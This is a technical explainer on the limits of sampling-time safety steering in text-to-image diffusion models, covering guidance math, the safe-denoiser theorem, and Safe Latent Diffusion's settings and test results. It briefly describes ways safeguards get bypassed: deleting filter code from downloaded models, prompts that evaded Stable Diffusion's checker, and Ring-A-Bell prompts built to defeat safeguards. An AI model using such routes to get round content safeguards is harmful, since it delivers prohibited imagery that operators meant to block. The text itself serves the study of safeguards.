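# Limits of sampling-time safety filtering in text-to-image generation

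## How a text-to-image model makes a picture, and where a safeguard can act

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. They all use diffusion or a closely related method, which starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web, and it can draw many things that the people who run it don't want, including nudity and gore.

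A *sampling-time safeguard* changes the step-by-step process by which a model generates an image, to keep out prohibited content. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Running the model is called "sampling" because each run draws one picture from all those the model could make for the prompt.

### From words to vectors

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) divides current models into three parts. A text encoder, a pretrained language model, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A denoising network generates the image, with those vectors as one of its inputs. A decoder then converts the network's output into pixels.

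The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) adopted this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion is based, because most of the information in a picture is detail that nobody notices, and processing it takes a lot of computation. Compressing each side by a factor of eight turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which each region of the grid draws on the prompt vectors most relevant to it. Because the half-made picture is a latent, a safeguard that checks it with an ordinary image classifier has to run the decoder first.

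Production systems commonly have a language model rewrite the user's prompt at greater length before it reaches the encoder. In an example from Abdulrahman and colleagues, the language model adds bare branches, light snow and an overcast sky to "a cherry tree in winter". A safeguard that checks only what the user typed will miss whatever the language model adds.

### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the scheme that later models adapted. Training begins with a real image x₀ and some random noise ε, mixed in known proportions:

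xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + bₜ · ε

Here t is the noise level. As t increases, aₜ falls from close to 1, where the image is nearly intact, to close to 0, where almost none of it remains. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. The network receives the mixture xₜ, the level t and, in a text-to-image model, the caption's vectors. It outputs ε̂, its estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between ε̂ and the true noise ε.

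Once there is an estimate of the noise, there is also an estimate of the picture. Solving the mixing formula for x₀ gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ · ε̂) / aₜ

The *denoiser* is the function that takes a noisy state and returns a best guess of the finished image. Its output at an intermediate step is the *clean-image estimate*. Many safeguards depend on this estimate because it can show what the picture is turning into while there is still time to change it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, describes a safeguard that applies a safety check designed for finished images to the clean-image estimate and uses the result to steer the remaining steps.

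To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. At each level, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the next, slightly cleaner state as a weighted sum of the clean-image estimate and the current state, plus a little fresh noise. In the original scheme, the estimate has a tiny weight at first and all the weight by the last step. No single step therefore determines the picture, and a safeguard that changes the noise prediction or the clean-image estimate at one step also changes every later state.

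Early in sampling, the estimate shows little of the final picture. It is an average over all the finished images that could lie behind the noisy state, so it is blurry. The formula also magnifies errors in the noise prediction at this stage. When aₜ is 0.2 and bₜ is about 0.98, it multiplies any error by nearly five; when the two values are swapped, it shrinks the error to about a fifth. Ho and colleagues tracked the estimate over whole runs and found that large-scale features appear first and details last, so the main subject of a picture should settle earlier than a detail such as a stain on a sleeve.

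### Flow matching

Newer models mostly use a variant called flow matching. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 all do. It mixes image and noise as before, but along a straight line, with t now running from 0 to 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀ instead of the noise. The velocity points from the image towards the noise, so the sampler takes a short step in the opposite direction, uses the network to compute a new velocity, and repeats. The clean-image estimate becomes x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v.

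Straighter paths can make image generation faster. Esser, Kulal and colleagues explain in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that a curved path takes many small steps to follow, each requiring one run of the network, while a perfectly straight one would take a single step. They trained 61 variants of diffusion and flow matching on two datasets to test the theory. The plain straight-line version ranked behind an older diffusion method. The best version overall also used straight lines, but spent more of its training on the middle noise levels, where prediction is hardest. Stable Diffusion 3 came out of that work.

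Safeguard designers developed many of their methods on older models that predict noise. In principle, these methods carry over to models that predict velocity or the image itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, treat the three kinds of prediction as fundamentally equivalent, since each converts into the others. In practice, the conversions differ in numerical stability, as *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) points out. In the formulas above, the velocity version multiplies an error by t, which never exceeds 1, while the noise version divides by a number that can be close to 0. A model that finishes in a handful of steps also gives a safeguard few chances to act, so settings tuned on a fifty-step sampler need testing again.

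### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. Nearly every system corrects this with *classifier-free guidance*, which strengthens a prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it. During training they blanked out the condition (in their case an image category, in later models the caption) in a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a condition and without one. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

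guided prediction = ε̂(xₜ, no prompt) + s · (ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − ε̂(xₜ, no prompt))

The first term is the noise the model would remove without a prompt, when any plausible picture would do. The difference in parentheses is what the prompt adds, a direction towards pictures that match it. The guidance scale, s, sets how far to go in that direction. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction by design. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 at one point of the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

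Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it, so their w equals s − 1. Before copying a setting from a paper, it helps to check which convention its code follows. They also found that stronger guidance makes individual images look better but reduces the variety among them.

Guidance is an obvious place to add a safeguard, because the sampler already adds a direction at every step and can add another. In *negative guidance*, the sampler computes the direction towards a named concept and subtracts it, which pushes the image away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early and much-copied safeguard, uses this idea and needs three noise predictions per step, where ordinary guidance needs two.

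### Five places to act

An operator can try to keep prohibited content out at any of five points.

1. The training data. If the model never learns from such images, it should be worse at drawing them. But according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, and still does not guarantee a clean model. The cleaning depends on automatic detectors, and *AEGIS* (2026) notes that some unsafe material gets past them.

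2. The model's weights. *Weight editing* changes the model's parameters, by retraining or by formula, so that it can no longer draw a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, presented this as permanent, something that a user could not get round even with the weights in hand. That was too optimistic. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) examined many such methods and concluded that they had not truly erased the concepts.

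3. The prompt. A blocklist or a text classifier can reject a request before the model runs, and a language model can reword it.

4. The sampling steps, by negative guidance or by one of its relatives.

5. The finished image. A classifier inspects the picture and withholds it if it fails. The public Stable Diffusion code includes such a safety checker.

Some methods fall on the boundary between the third and fourth. They leave the user's wording alone but alter the vectors that the text encoder produces from it, either once at the start or at every step. They count as sampling-time safeguards here because they change the course of generation while the model stays fixed. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) uses a broader category, inference-time safeguards, which includes everything that leaves the generator unchanged, even prompt moderation.

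The main appeal of safeguards that act on the sampling steps is that they require no retraining. An operator can add one to a model that somebody else trained, and can change it in minutes. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, defines the prohibited concept in a line of ordinary words in the code, so an operator can extend it to weapons by adding the word "weapons". Making the same change by editing the model's weights would require another round of editing and testing.

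A sampling-time safeguard is easy to remove as well as to change, because it consists of a few extra lines in the sampling code that whoever runs the code can delete. The check on finished images has the same weakness, and people have taken advantage of it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) tried prompts that they knew Stable Diffusion's own checker would block on a public image site and got the pictures, apparently without any restriction. This weakness matters little for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, since its users never touch the code, but people who download a model can choose whether to keep the safeguard.

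### How researchers score a safeguard

Studies of these methods use the same few measures again and again.

- NudeNet is an image classifier that detects exposed body parts and gives a probability that a picture contains nudity.
- Q16 is an image classifier for inappropriate content more broadly, violence and self-harm as well as sex.
- *Attack success rate* is the fraction of test prompts whose image a classifier still marks as prohibited; Kim and colleagues, for example, count an image when NudeNet's probability exceeds 0.6.
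- FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better.
- CLIP score is the similarity between a picture and its prompt as computed by CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and higher is better.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safeguard has an FID of about 25 and a CLIP score of about 31 on ordinary captions in Kim and colleagues' tests. Its attack success rate is 96 percent on 1,000 prompts built to defeat safeguards. These numbers need to be read together, because a model that returned only grey static would have an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore report CLIP score as a stand-in for *prompt fidelity*, meaning how well an image matches the permitted part of the prompt, although CLIP compares the image with the whole prompt, including the prohibited part.

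### Incidental and central content

A filter on the prompt or the finished image can refuse a request, but steering ordinarily cannot, because the sampler runs to the end and produces a picture. Whether that picture is useful to the person who asked depends on what role the prohibited content plays in the request.

*Incidental content* is prohibited content that could be removed and leave an image that still answers the prompt. For example, if an operator prohibits blood and a user asks for a medieval battle at dawn, many of the pictures will contain blood, but without it they would still show a battle at dawn. Prohibited content is *central* when it is what the prompt asks for, so little of the request survives its removal. If the prompt asks for a close-up of a gory wound, removing the gore might leave only a patch of healthy skin.

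Incidental content is common, and users may not have intended it. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country followed by the word "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. Such a prompt could equally be a request for a comparison of average builds. On average, 35 percent of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75 percent did. A clothed version of each of those images would have answered the prompt equally well, so a safeguard only had to steer the sampler toward it.

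When the prohibited content is central to the prompt, no picture can both follow the prompt and leave that content out. Following the prompt more closely brings the content back, and if a safeguard works perfectly, the user gets a picture of something else. In many requests, the prohibited content is neither clearly central nor clearly incidental. A picture of an army surgeon at work after a battle needs some sign of injury to make sense, but it hardly needs an open wound in the foreground.

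## Working out how much of a request is prohibited, and why it matters

Calling prohibited content "central" to a request can mean that the model often produces a prohibited picture for that prompt when no safeguard is running, that little of the request's meaning is left without the content, or that the content fills much of the picture.

Prohibited content can be central to a request in three senses: it appears in most of the generated images, it covers much of each image, or the request can't be met without it. A close-up of a gory wound is central in all three, but other requests are central in only some. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) gives a harmless example. When asked for a gentleman of the 1800s with a cane and "without a mustache", Stable Diffusion will almost certainly give him one, because the text encoder handles negation badly.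 If an operator had prohibited moustaches, close to 100 percent of the images would contain prohibited content, even though the moustache covers very little of the canvas and a clean-shaven gentleman would fit the request better.

A style can fill the whole picture and still be incidental to the request. When Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", it produced pictures in the style of Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt never names. A picture of Barbie in another painter's style would have met the request just as well. In the opposite case, a prompt might ask for a coin on a wide beach, stamped with a banned emblem that takes up a few dozen pixels but is the whole point of the picture.

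Frequency also depends on the model, while the meaning of a prompt does not. Kim and colleagues ran the same 79 nudity prompts, from a test set called Ring-A-Bell, through two versions of Stable Diffusion. NudeNet flagged 79.7 percent of the images from version 1.4 and 30.4 percent of those from version 3. The requests were identical. (Ring-A-Bell's makers designed its prompts to get past safeguards on older models, which may explain part of the drop.)

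Here, *central* always refers to meaning. If a model follows its prompts well, central content will also be frequent, because most pictures that answer the prompt contain it. Content can also be frequent without being central, as the moustache shows. But of the three, only frequency appears in the mathematics of sampling.

### The prohibited share and the ideal output

When a model with no safeguard is given a prompt, each run draws a picture from a probability distribution p. The *prohibited share*, π, is the probability that a picture drawn from p contains prohibited content.

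The natural target for a safeguard is the model's own distribution with the prohibited pictures removed. This ideal output, q, assigns prohibited pictures zero probability and divides the probability of every other picture by 1 − π, so that the total is 1 again. The safe pictures keep their relative proportions, so if bloodless battle scenes were twice as likely to have fog as clear sky, they still are.

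Total variation distance is one measure of how far q is from p. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the two distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The prohibited pictures lose a total probability of π, and the safe pictures gain the same amount because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The total variation distance is therefore half of π + π, which equals π, the prohibited share.

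Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over pictures drawn from q. Every such picture is safe, and for every safe picture q/p is 1/(1 − π). The average is therefore

KL(q‖p) = −log(1 − π)

No safeguard that blocks every prohibited picture can do better on either measure. Such a safeguard must move a probability of at least π onto safe pictures, so its total variation distance from p is at least π. For KL divergence, let m be any distribution over safe pictures. Since p equals (1 − π) · q on those pictures, KL(m‖p) = KL(m‖q) − log(1 − π). The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when m = q, so the divergence is at least −log(1 − π). A large departure from the model's original distribution is therefore unavoidable when π is high.

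A simple way to get the ideal output exactly is to generate a picture, check it, and start again if it is prohibited. Each try succeeds with probability 1 − π, so the average number of tries is 1/(1 − π). The table shows how this average grows with π. Its last column assumes a checker that misses 5 percent of prohibited pictures and never rejects a safe one.

| Prohibited share π | Total variation distance | KL divergence (natural log) | Average tries with a perfect checker | Accepted pictures that are prohibited, with a 5 percent miss rate |
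|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 5 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 20 | 49 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 100 | 83 percent |

These are averages, and an unlucky user waits much longer. A user needs 90 tries for a 99 percent chance of at least one safe picture at π = 0.95, and 459 at π = 0.99. Kim and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 3.18 seconds per image on a high-end consumer graphics card, so 100 tries would take more than five minutes.

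The last column arguably shows the bigger problem. At π = 0.99, safe pictures are so rare that the few bad ones the checker misses outnumber them. The same checker lets through one bad picture in a thousand on an ordinary prompt, but most of the pictures it lets through on this one are bad. An error rate measured on a broad mix of prompts will not show this.

An operator can estimate π for a prompt by turning the safeguard off, generating a batch of images and counting the prohibited ones. A hundred images are enough to separate 0.02 from 0.50, but they give a much less useful estimate near the top of the range. If 99 out of 100 are prohibited, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 0.946 to 0.9997, and the average wait anything from 18 tries to almost 4,000. A figure for a whole set of prompts, such as the 79.7 percent above, is an average, so it could come from prompts that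 are all near 0.8 or from a set in which four-fifths are near 1 and the rest near 0.

### The safe-denoiser theorem

Retrying discards whole runs. Steering is meant to sample from the same distribution in one run, and Kim and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle.

Suppose sampling has reached a noisy state xₜ. Many finished images are consistent with xₜ, some safe and some prohibited. Let r be the probability that the finished image is prohibited, given xₜ. At the start, xₜ is pure noise and carries no information about the image, so r equals π. As sampling removes the noise, r moves towards 0 or 1.

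Kim and colleagues compare three denoisers, all of which are averages:

- the data denoiser, D, averages over all the images that could lie behind xₜ, and is what the trained model approximates;
- the safe denoiser, S, averages over the safe ones only;
- the unsafe denoiser, U, averages over the prohibited ones only.

The average of a whole group is the average of its parts, each weighted by its size. So

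D = (1 − r) · S + r · U

A sampler that used S at every step would produce the ideal output, apart from the usual small errors of taking finite steps. To find S, subtract r · U from both sides and divide by 1 − r:

S = (D − r · U) / (1 − r)

Since 1/(1 − r) is the same as 1 + r/(1 − r), this becomes

S = D + [r / (1 − r)] · (D − U)

By the theorem, the correction is the gap between the data denoiser and the unsafe denoiser, multiplied by the odds that the current state leads to a prohibited image. The formula looks like classifier-free guidance, but the weight depends on the state and changes from step to step, so the operator doesn't choose it.

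Kim and colleagues instead write the weight as the prohibited images' contribution to the probability of xₜ divided by the safe images' contribution. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals r/(1 − r). Their proof splits an integral over all images into two parts. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) use the shorter derivation above to prove a version for text, in which each word position has its own r. Koulischer and colleagues had already derived the same odds in 2024 by asking how to guide a model towards "everything but" a concept.

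The proof requires only that the images divide into safe and prohibited and that r is below 1. It works for any π below 1, and it still holds if all the averages are over images for one particular prompt. Mathematically, then, the theorem covers central content, but problems arise when the sampler has to estimate the quantities in it.

### How errors grow as r approaches 1

Rearranging the first equation shows how large the gap is:

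D − U = (1 − r) · (S − U)

When r is close to 1, the current state almost certainly came from a prohibited image, so the data denoiser and the unsafe denoiser give nearly the same answer. The gap between them shrinks towards zero while the weight, r/(1 − r), grows without limit. In exact arithmetic, the correction, which is their product, stays a sensible size. But a real sampler can only estimate the gap, and the weight also multiplies the error in that estimate.

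Suppose, for example, that each image is a single number, with every safe image at +1 and every prohibited image at −1. Then S = 1, U = −1 and D = 1 − 2r. Now suppose the sampler's estimate of the gap is off by 0.05.

| r | Data denoiser D | True gap D − U | Weight r/(1 − r) | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 19 | 0.95 |
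| 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 99 | 4.95 |

The error is harmless in the top row, but in the bottom row it is more than twice the distance between the two clusters. Its sign determines the direction in which the output misses. If the estimated gap is 0.07 instead of 0.02, the output ends up at 5.95, far beyond the safe images. If the estimate is −0.03, the correction points the wrong way and the output ends up at −3.95, further from the safe images than where it began.

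Real denoisers work in thousands of dimensions, so there's no direct way to say whether an error of 0.05 is realistic, but it isn't large. Early in sampling, when r is still close to π, the formula for the clean-image estimate can magnify errors about fivefold, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise is enough to produce an error of 0.05 in the estimate.

Small errors in r can also change the output substantially when r is near 1. If the true value is 0.99 but the sampler estimates 0.98, the weight falls from 99 to 49 and the output lands at 0, halfway between the clusters. When r is small, an error of the same size, from 0.02 to 0.03, moves the output by only about 0.02. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Koulischer and colleagues' method in *Concept Removal Guidance*. They write that the weight is "extremely sensitive" when the estimated probability is near 1, so practical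 implementations have to clamp it.

Clamping the weight at 10 prevents the wild outputs but can leave the correction too small. In the bottom row, the sampler gets a correction of 0.2 where it needed 1.98, so it ends up at −0.78, still next to the prohibited images. When r is 0.02, the clamp makes no difference. A clamped sampler therefore behaves as the theorem prescribes on easy prompts but falls short on prompts where nearly all the content is prohibited.

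Kim and colleagues show the effect of using the wrong weight in two dimensions, where they could plot the safe and unsafe regions. With half the correct weight, some samples stayed in the unsafe region. With the correct weight, the samples avoided it and covered the whole safe region. With double the correct weight, they also avoided the safe area around the unsafe region. When r is 0.99, an error of only 0.01 in r is enough to make the odds wrong by a factor of two.

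Choi and colleagues also object that r may not be well defined. Koulischer and colleagues' derivation compares a concept with its opposite. This works for a model that draws one of ten kinds of object, where "not a cat" means the other nine. But for an open-ended text prompt, "not violent" isn't a single coherent class, so the concept has no definite opposite. In practice, an operator can define what is prohibited with an image classifier, for instance by prohibiting any picture that NudeNet scores above 0.6 and allowing the rest. This settles the definition, but r is still hard to estimate from a half-made picture.

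Applying the theorem to real image generators is an inference, since this argument includes no measurements of a real safeguard. The problem could be less severe in practice. One bad correction in the early steps moves the state only slightly, and random errors partly cancel over many steps, though errors in a consistent direction don't. If early steering succeeds, r falls and the later corrections become easy. Practical methods also avoid computing the odds. Kim and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the numerator of the weight, scaled by a constant, because computing the denominator would require a pass over all the safe training data at every step. Without a denominator that can approach zero, the weight can't explode, but it also can't grow as fast as the theorem requires when nearly everything is prohibited. The likely failure is therefore the same as the clamped sampler's, with too little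 correction where the most is needed.

### The assumption that prohibited data are rare

In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) adapt the theorem to language models that write by filling in a masked passage over many steps. They assume that the safe part of the training data is much larger than the unsafe part, because developers filter web-scale data before training, which leaves a small residue of hazardous, copyrighted or private material. An operator can also list a modest number of things to avoid, but could never list everything acceptable.

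If the unsafe set is comparable in size to the safe one, they write, the correction would have to "remove a large share of the model's own distribution", and retraining is the right remedy. This judgement is based on the form of the equation, and it agrees with the arithmetic above. *The Tokens Strike Back*, which extends the method, repeats the assumption. Both papers acknowledge that the working algorithm only approximates the theorem, and the earlier one calls it "not a safety certificate". On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the algorithm lowered the rate of hazardous completions from 38.4 to 32.6 percent in one model, whereas the exact safe denoiser would have lowered it to zero.

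The assumption that prohibited images are rare applies to the training data as a whole, and it can fail once there is a prompt. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows gore. Without a prompt, π is about 0.001, but nearly all the images that match "a close-up of a gory wound" are prohibited. A model that follows this prompt samples from those matching images, so the assumption fails. Koulischer and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they expect the probability of the unwanted concept to be low at the start of sampling, so that guidance starts out weak.

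In Kim and colleagues' text-to-image version, the correction applies only to the prediction made without a prompt. The classifier-free guidance term stays the same or comes from a separate text-based safeguard. At the start of a run, the correction's weight therefore depends on the odds that any image the model might draw is prohibited, which are about 0.001 in the example. For the wound prompt, with π = 0.99, the odds are 99, so applying the theorem to that prompt's images would require a weight nearly 100,000 times larger. The prompt-free odds also rise as the wound takes shape, but by then the image's main subject may already be fixed.

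### Whether the output has to be faithful

So far the standard has been the ideal output, which is the safe distribution closest to the model's original one. A provider might object that it would accept any safe picture, even one unrelated to the prompt. In that case, it has no reason to make 100 attempts or to care about the model's original proportions.

For central content, such as the gory wound, the objection is strong. If the model draws gore 99 times in 100, the remaining picture is probably one where it failed to follow the prompt or botched the image. The ideal output consists entirely of such failures, and nobody would design a service to deliver them. A provider willing to give up faithfulness to the prompt can replace it with "a bowl of fruit" and get a safe picture on the first try. Not all researchers aim for the ideal output. Choi and colleagues look for the smallest change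 to the noise prediction that brings the estimated presence of a concept below a threshold. Kim and colleagues note that a generator steered away from Chihuahuas may draw something like a golden retriever, which they count as a success.

But lowering the standard doesn't remove the problem with errors. In the one-dimensional case, the only images are at +1 and −1, so an output of 5.95 or −3.95 isn't an image at all. In a real generator, a correction that far off might produce a garbled image, or later steps might pull the state back towards something the model can draw, which for this prompt is mostly the prohibited content. A provider who cares only about safety still needs the steering to produce a safe image. If any picture will do, not running the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

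The objection is much weaker for incidental content, even when π is high. For Schramowski and colleagues' "body" prompt with Japan as the country, π was above 0.75, but the ideal output is the pictures without nudity. Getting one takes about four tries on average, and the odds of nudity at the start of sampling are about 3 to 1, which a steering method might be able to handle. Returning an unrelated picture, such as a bowl of fruit, would fail that user for no reason. A person or a classifier has to examine the prompt to distinguish it from one whose user wants nudity and gets it three times in four, because counting images gives about the same π for both.

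## Steering the image away from a named concept

The simplest way to steer a picture away from something is to name it in a second prompt, called a *negative prompt*. Many image generators have a field for it. For example, a user who wants a clean-shaven gentleman leaves the mustache out of the main prompt and types "a mustache" in the negative prompt field.

The formulas below use three noise predictions that the network makes at a given sampling step: n with no prompt, p with the user's prompt, and u with the unwanted concept as the prompt. Ordinary classifier-free guidance is n + s · (p − n), where s is the guidance scale.

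The name "negative prompt" covers two different formulas. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, describe the replacement formula, which puts u where n used to be:

guided prediction = u + s · (p − u)

This costs nothing extra, since the network still runs twice per step. The subtraction formula keeps ordinary guidance and takes away a separate term of strength w, for which the network has to run a third time:

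guided prediction = n + s · (p − n) − w · (u − n)

The two formulas behave differently when the unwanted concept is the subject of the picture. In the extreme case, the prompt and the concept produce the same prediction, so p = u. Replacement then returns u, the model's ordinary prediction for the concept. The negative prompt removes the exaggeration that guidance adds, but the model still draws the concept. Subtraction returns n + (s − w) · (u − n), which moves the picture towards the concept if w is smaller than s and away from it if w is larger. If they are equal, the prompt has no effect. Real prompts rarely match a list of banned words exactly, but a close match gives nearly the same result.

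Koulischer and colleagues object to any constant weight for negative guidance, because a repelling force should be strongest close to the unwanted images and fade to nothing far away from them. Guidance pulls hardest on states that are far from its target, so reversing its sign repels those distant states most strongly. They tested this on one-dimensional data with several clusters, one of which was to be avoided. Constant negative guidance failed to reproduce the remaining clusters, while guidance weighted by the exact odds reproduced them. They add that the failure may be less stark in the many dimensions of a real image. According to *VSF* (2025), Ban and colleagues found in 2024 that negative prompts also work with a delay, by neutralising content that has already begun to appear.

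### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is a subtraction method that decides separately for each number in the latent how hard to push. By default, u is the prediction for a list of 20 terms, from "hate" and "harassment" to "weapons" and "cruelty". The guided prediction is

n + s · (p − n − γ), with γ = μ · (u − n)

The safety term, γ, is the direction towards the unsafe concept multiplied by a factor μ. The sampler sets μ at each position by comparing p with u. If p − u is at or above a threshold λ, it treats the prompt as not leading towards the unsafe concept and sets μ to 0. Otherwise, it multiplies the absolute value of p − u by a safety scale and caps the result at 1. Because the threshold test uses the signed difference, μ is also nonzero where p is far below u.

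At the point in the earlier example, n = 0.2 and p = 0.3, and ordinary guidance at scale 7.5 gives 0.95. If u = 0.32, the gap is −0.02, which is below the threshold. With a safety scale of 200, the scaled gap has magnitude 4, so the cap sets μ to 1. Then γ = 0.12, and the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.05.

The published formula for μ appears to contain a mistake. Schramowski and colleagues print it, in both the equation and the pseudo-code, as the larger of 1 and the scaled gap, which would make 1 the minimum. But they also write that they clip the factor to avoid image artifacts, and that a larger safety scale sets more values to 1. Both statements fit only a rule that takes the smaller of the two, which is how Yu and Moon (2025) write it in *SP-Guard*. At the highest recommended scale, 5,000, the printed rule would also give a factor of 100 in the example and a guided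 prediction of about −89, although the noise the network is trained to predict rarely falls outside −4 to 4. It is worth checking that an installed copy of SLD caps the factor at 1.

With the cap in place, the push is weakest where the prompt and the unsafe concept coincide, because μ grows with the gap between them. Yu and Moon point out that a safeguard needs the reverse. Large safety scales mostly hide the problem. Suppose u is 0.302 in the example, almost the same as p. A scale of 200 gives μ = 0.4 and a guided prediction of 0.64, not far below the unprotected 0.95. A scale of 2,000 raises μ to 1 and lowers the prediction to 0.185. At that scale, μ is below 1 only where the gap is smaller than 0.0005, so the factor works more or less as an on-off switch.

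But the cap also means that, without a further term, SLD can at most cancel the effect of a prompt centered on the unsafe concept, and can't steer the image away from that concept. When p and u nearly coincide and μ is 1, the two directions cancel and the guided prediction is roughly n. The model then continues as if it had no prompt, starting from a noisy state that may already contain the beginnings of the subject.

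### Momentum and the four strength settings

That further term is momentum. At each step, the sampler updates a running average of past values of γ and adds a fraction of it to the new γ:

γ = μ · (u − n) + m · ν

next ν = β · ν + (1 − β) · γ

Here ν is the running average, m sets how much of it to add, and β sets how slowly it changes. The push grows at positions where it keeps the same direction. If μ · (u − n) stayed constant, m = 0.5 would eventually double γ, and with β = 0.7 the multiplier would reach about 1.8 after ten steps. For a prompt that coincides with the unsafe concept, doubling γ turns n into n − s · (u − n), which pushes the image away from the concept. In practice the directions change as the picture changes, so these figures only show the size of the effect.

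SLD also has a warm-up period, a number of initial steps in which the sampler computes γ but does not apply it. Momentum builds up during these steps. Schramowski and colleagues recommend four combinations of settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Momentum m | β | Gap at which μ reaches 1 | Images flagged in SLD's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | – | – | 39 percent |
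| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.005 | 29 percent |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 19 percent |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 13 percent |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0002 | 9 percent |

Unlike the other settings, the maximum setting applies the push to nearly the whole image, because its threshold is 1, and starts at the first step. Schramowski and colleagues write that its results often resemble those of a plain negative prompt.

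They also report that the weak setting is usually enough to remove superficial blood splatters, but that severe injuries need a stronger one. The weak setting may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images while leaving it in oil paintings. The medium setting tends to put the figure in a bikini, and the two highest settings tend to use something closer to a dress.

### SLD's own test

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues assembled Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users and likely to produce inappropriate images. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, treating only exposed genitalia as nudity. The inappropriate share fell from 39 percent without a safeguard to 9 percent at SLD's maximum setting. A negative prompt using SLD's list of terms reduced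 it to 18 percent.

The 9 percent figure is hard to interpret because the classifiers' false-positive rate is about as high. Q16 flags some harmless pictures, and Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting are false alarms. If so, SLD worked better than the 9 percent figure indicates. But a test this noisy can't distinguish a safeguard that fails once in a hundred images from one that fails once in twenty.

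If a user tries 25 prompts from the set without a safeguard, the worst of them is expected to produce inappropriate images 96 percent of the time. SLD lowers this worst-case estimate to 72 percent at the strong setting and only to 60 percent at the maximum.

The flagged images must cluster in certain prompts to produce figures this high. If every image had an independent 9 percent chance of being flagged, the worst of 25 batches of ten would contain about three flagged images on average, not six. An operator therefore can't assume that a 9 percent average means a 9 percent risk for each prompt. Some of the clusters may be false alarms, since Q16 can make the same mistake about ten similar pictures. The expected worst case at the maximum setting was 36 percent for prompts about sex and 67 percent for "shocking" ones. I2P marks prompts as "hard" if they produce mostly inappropriate images.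 These would be the natural place to look for central content, but the main results don't report them separately.

SLD degraded images for harmless prompts only modestly. FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the maximum setting, and participants in a user study rated SLD's images as equal to or better than the originals about 60 percent of the time, both for quality and for match to the prompt.

### The "country body" experiment

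Schramowski and colleagues' other test used the prompts that combine a country with the word "body". In the training data, over 90 percent of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries. The images Stable Diffusion generated followed the same pattern.

When the experiment was repeated with SLD at the strong setting, the average share of nude images fell from 35 to 9.25 percent. For Japan, which had the highest share without SLD, it fell from over 75 percent to 12 percent.

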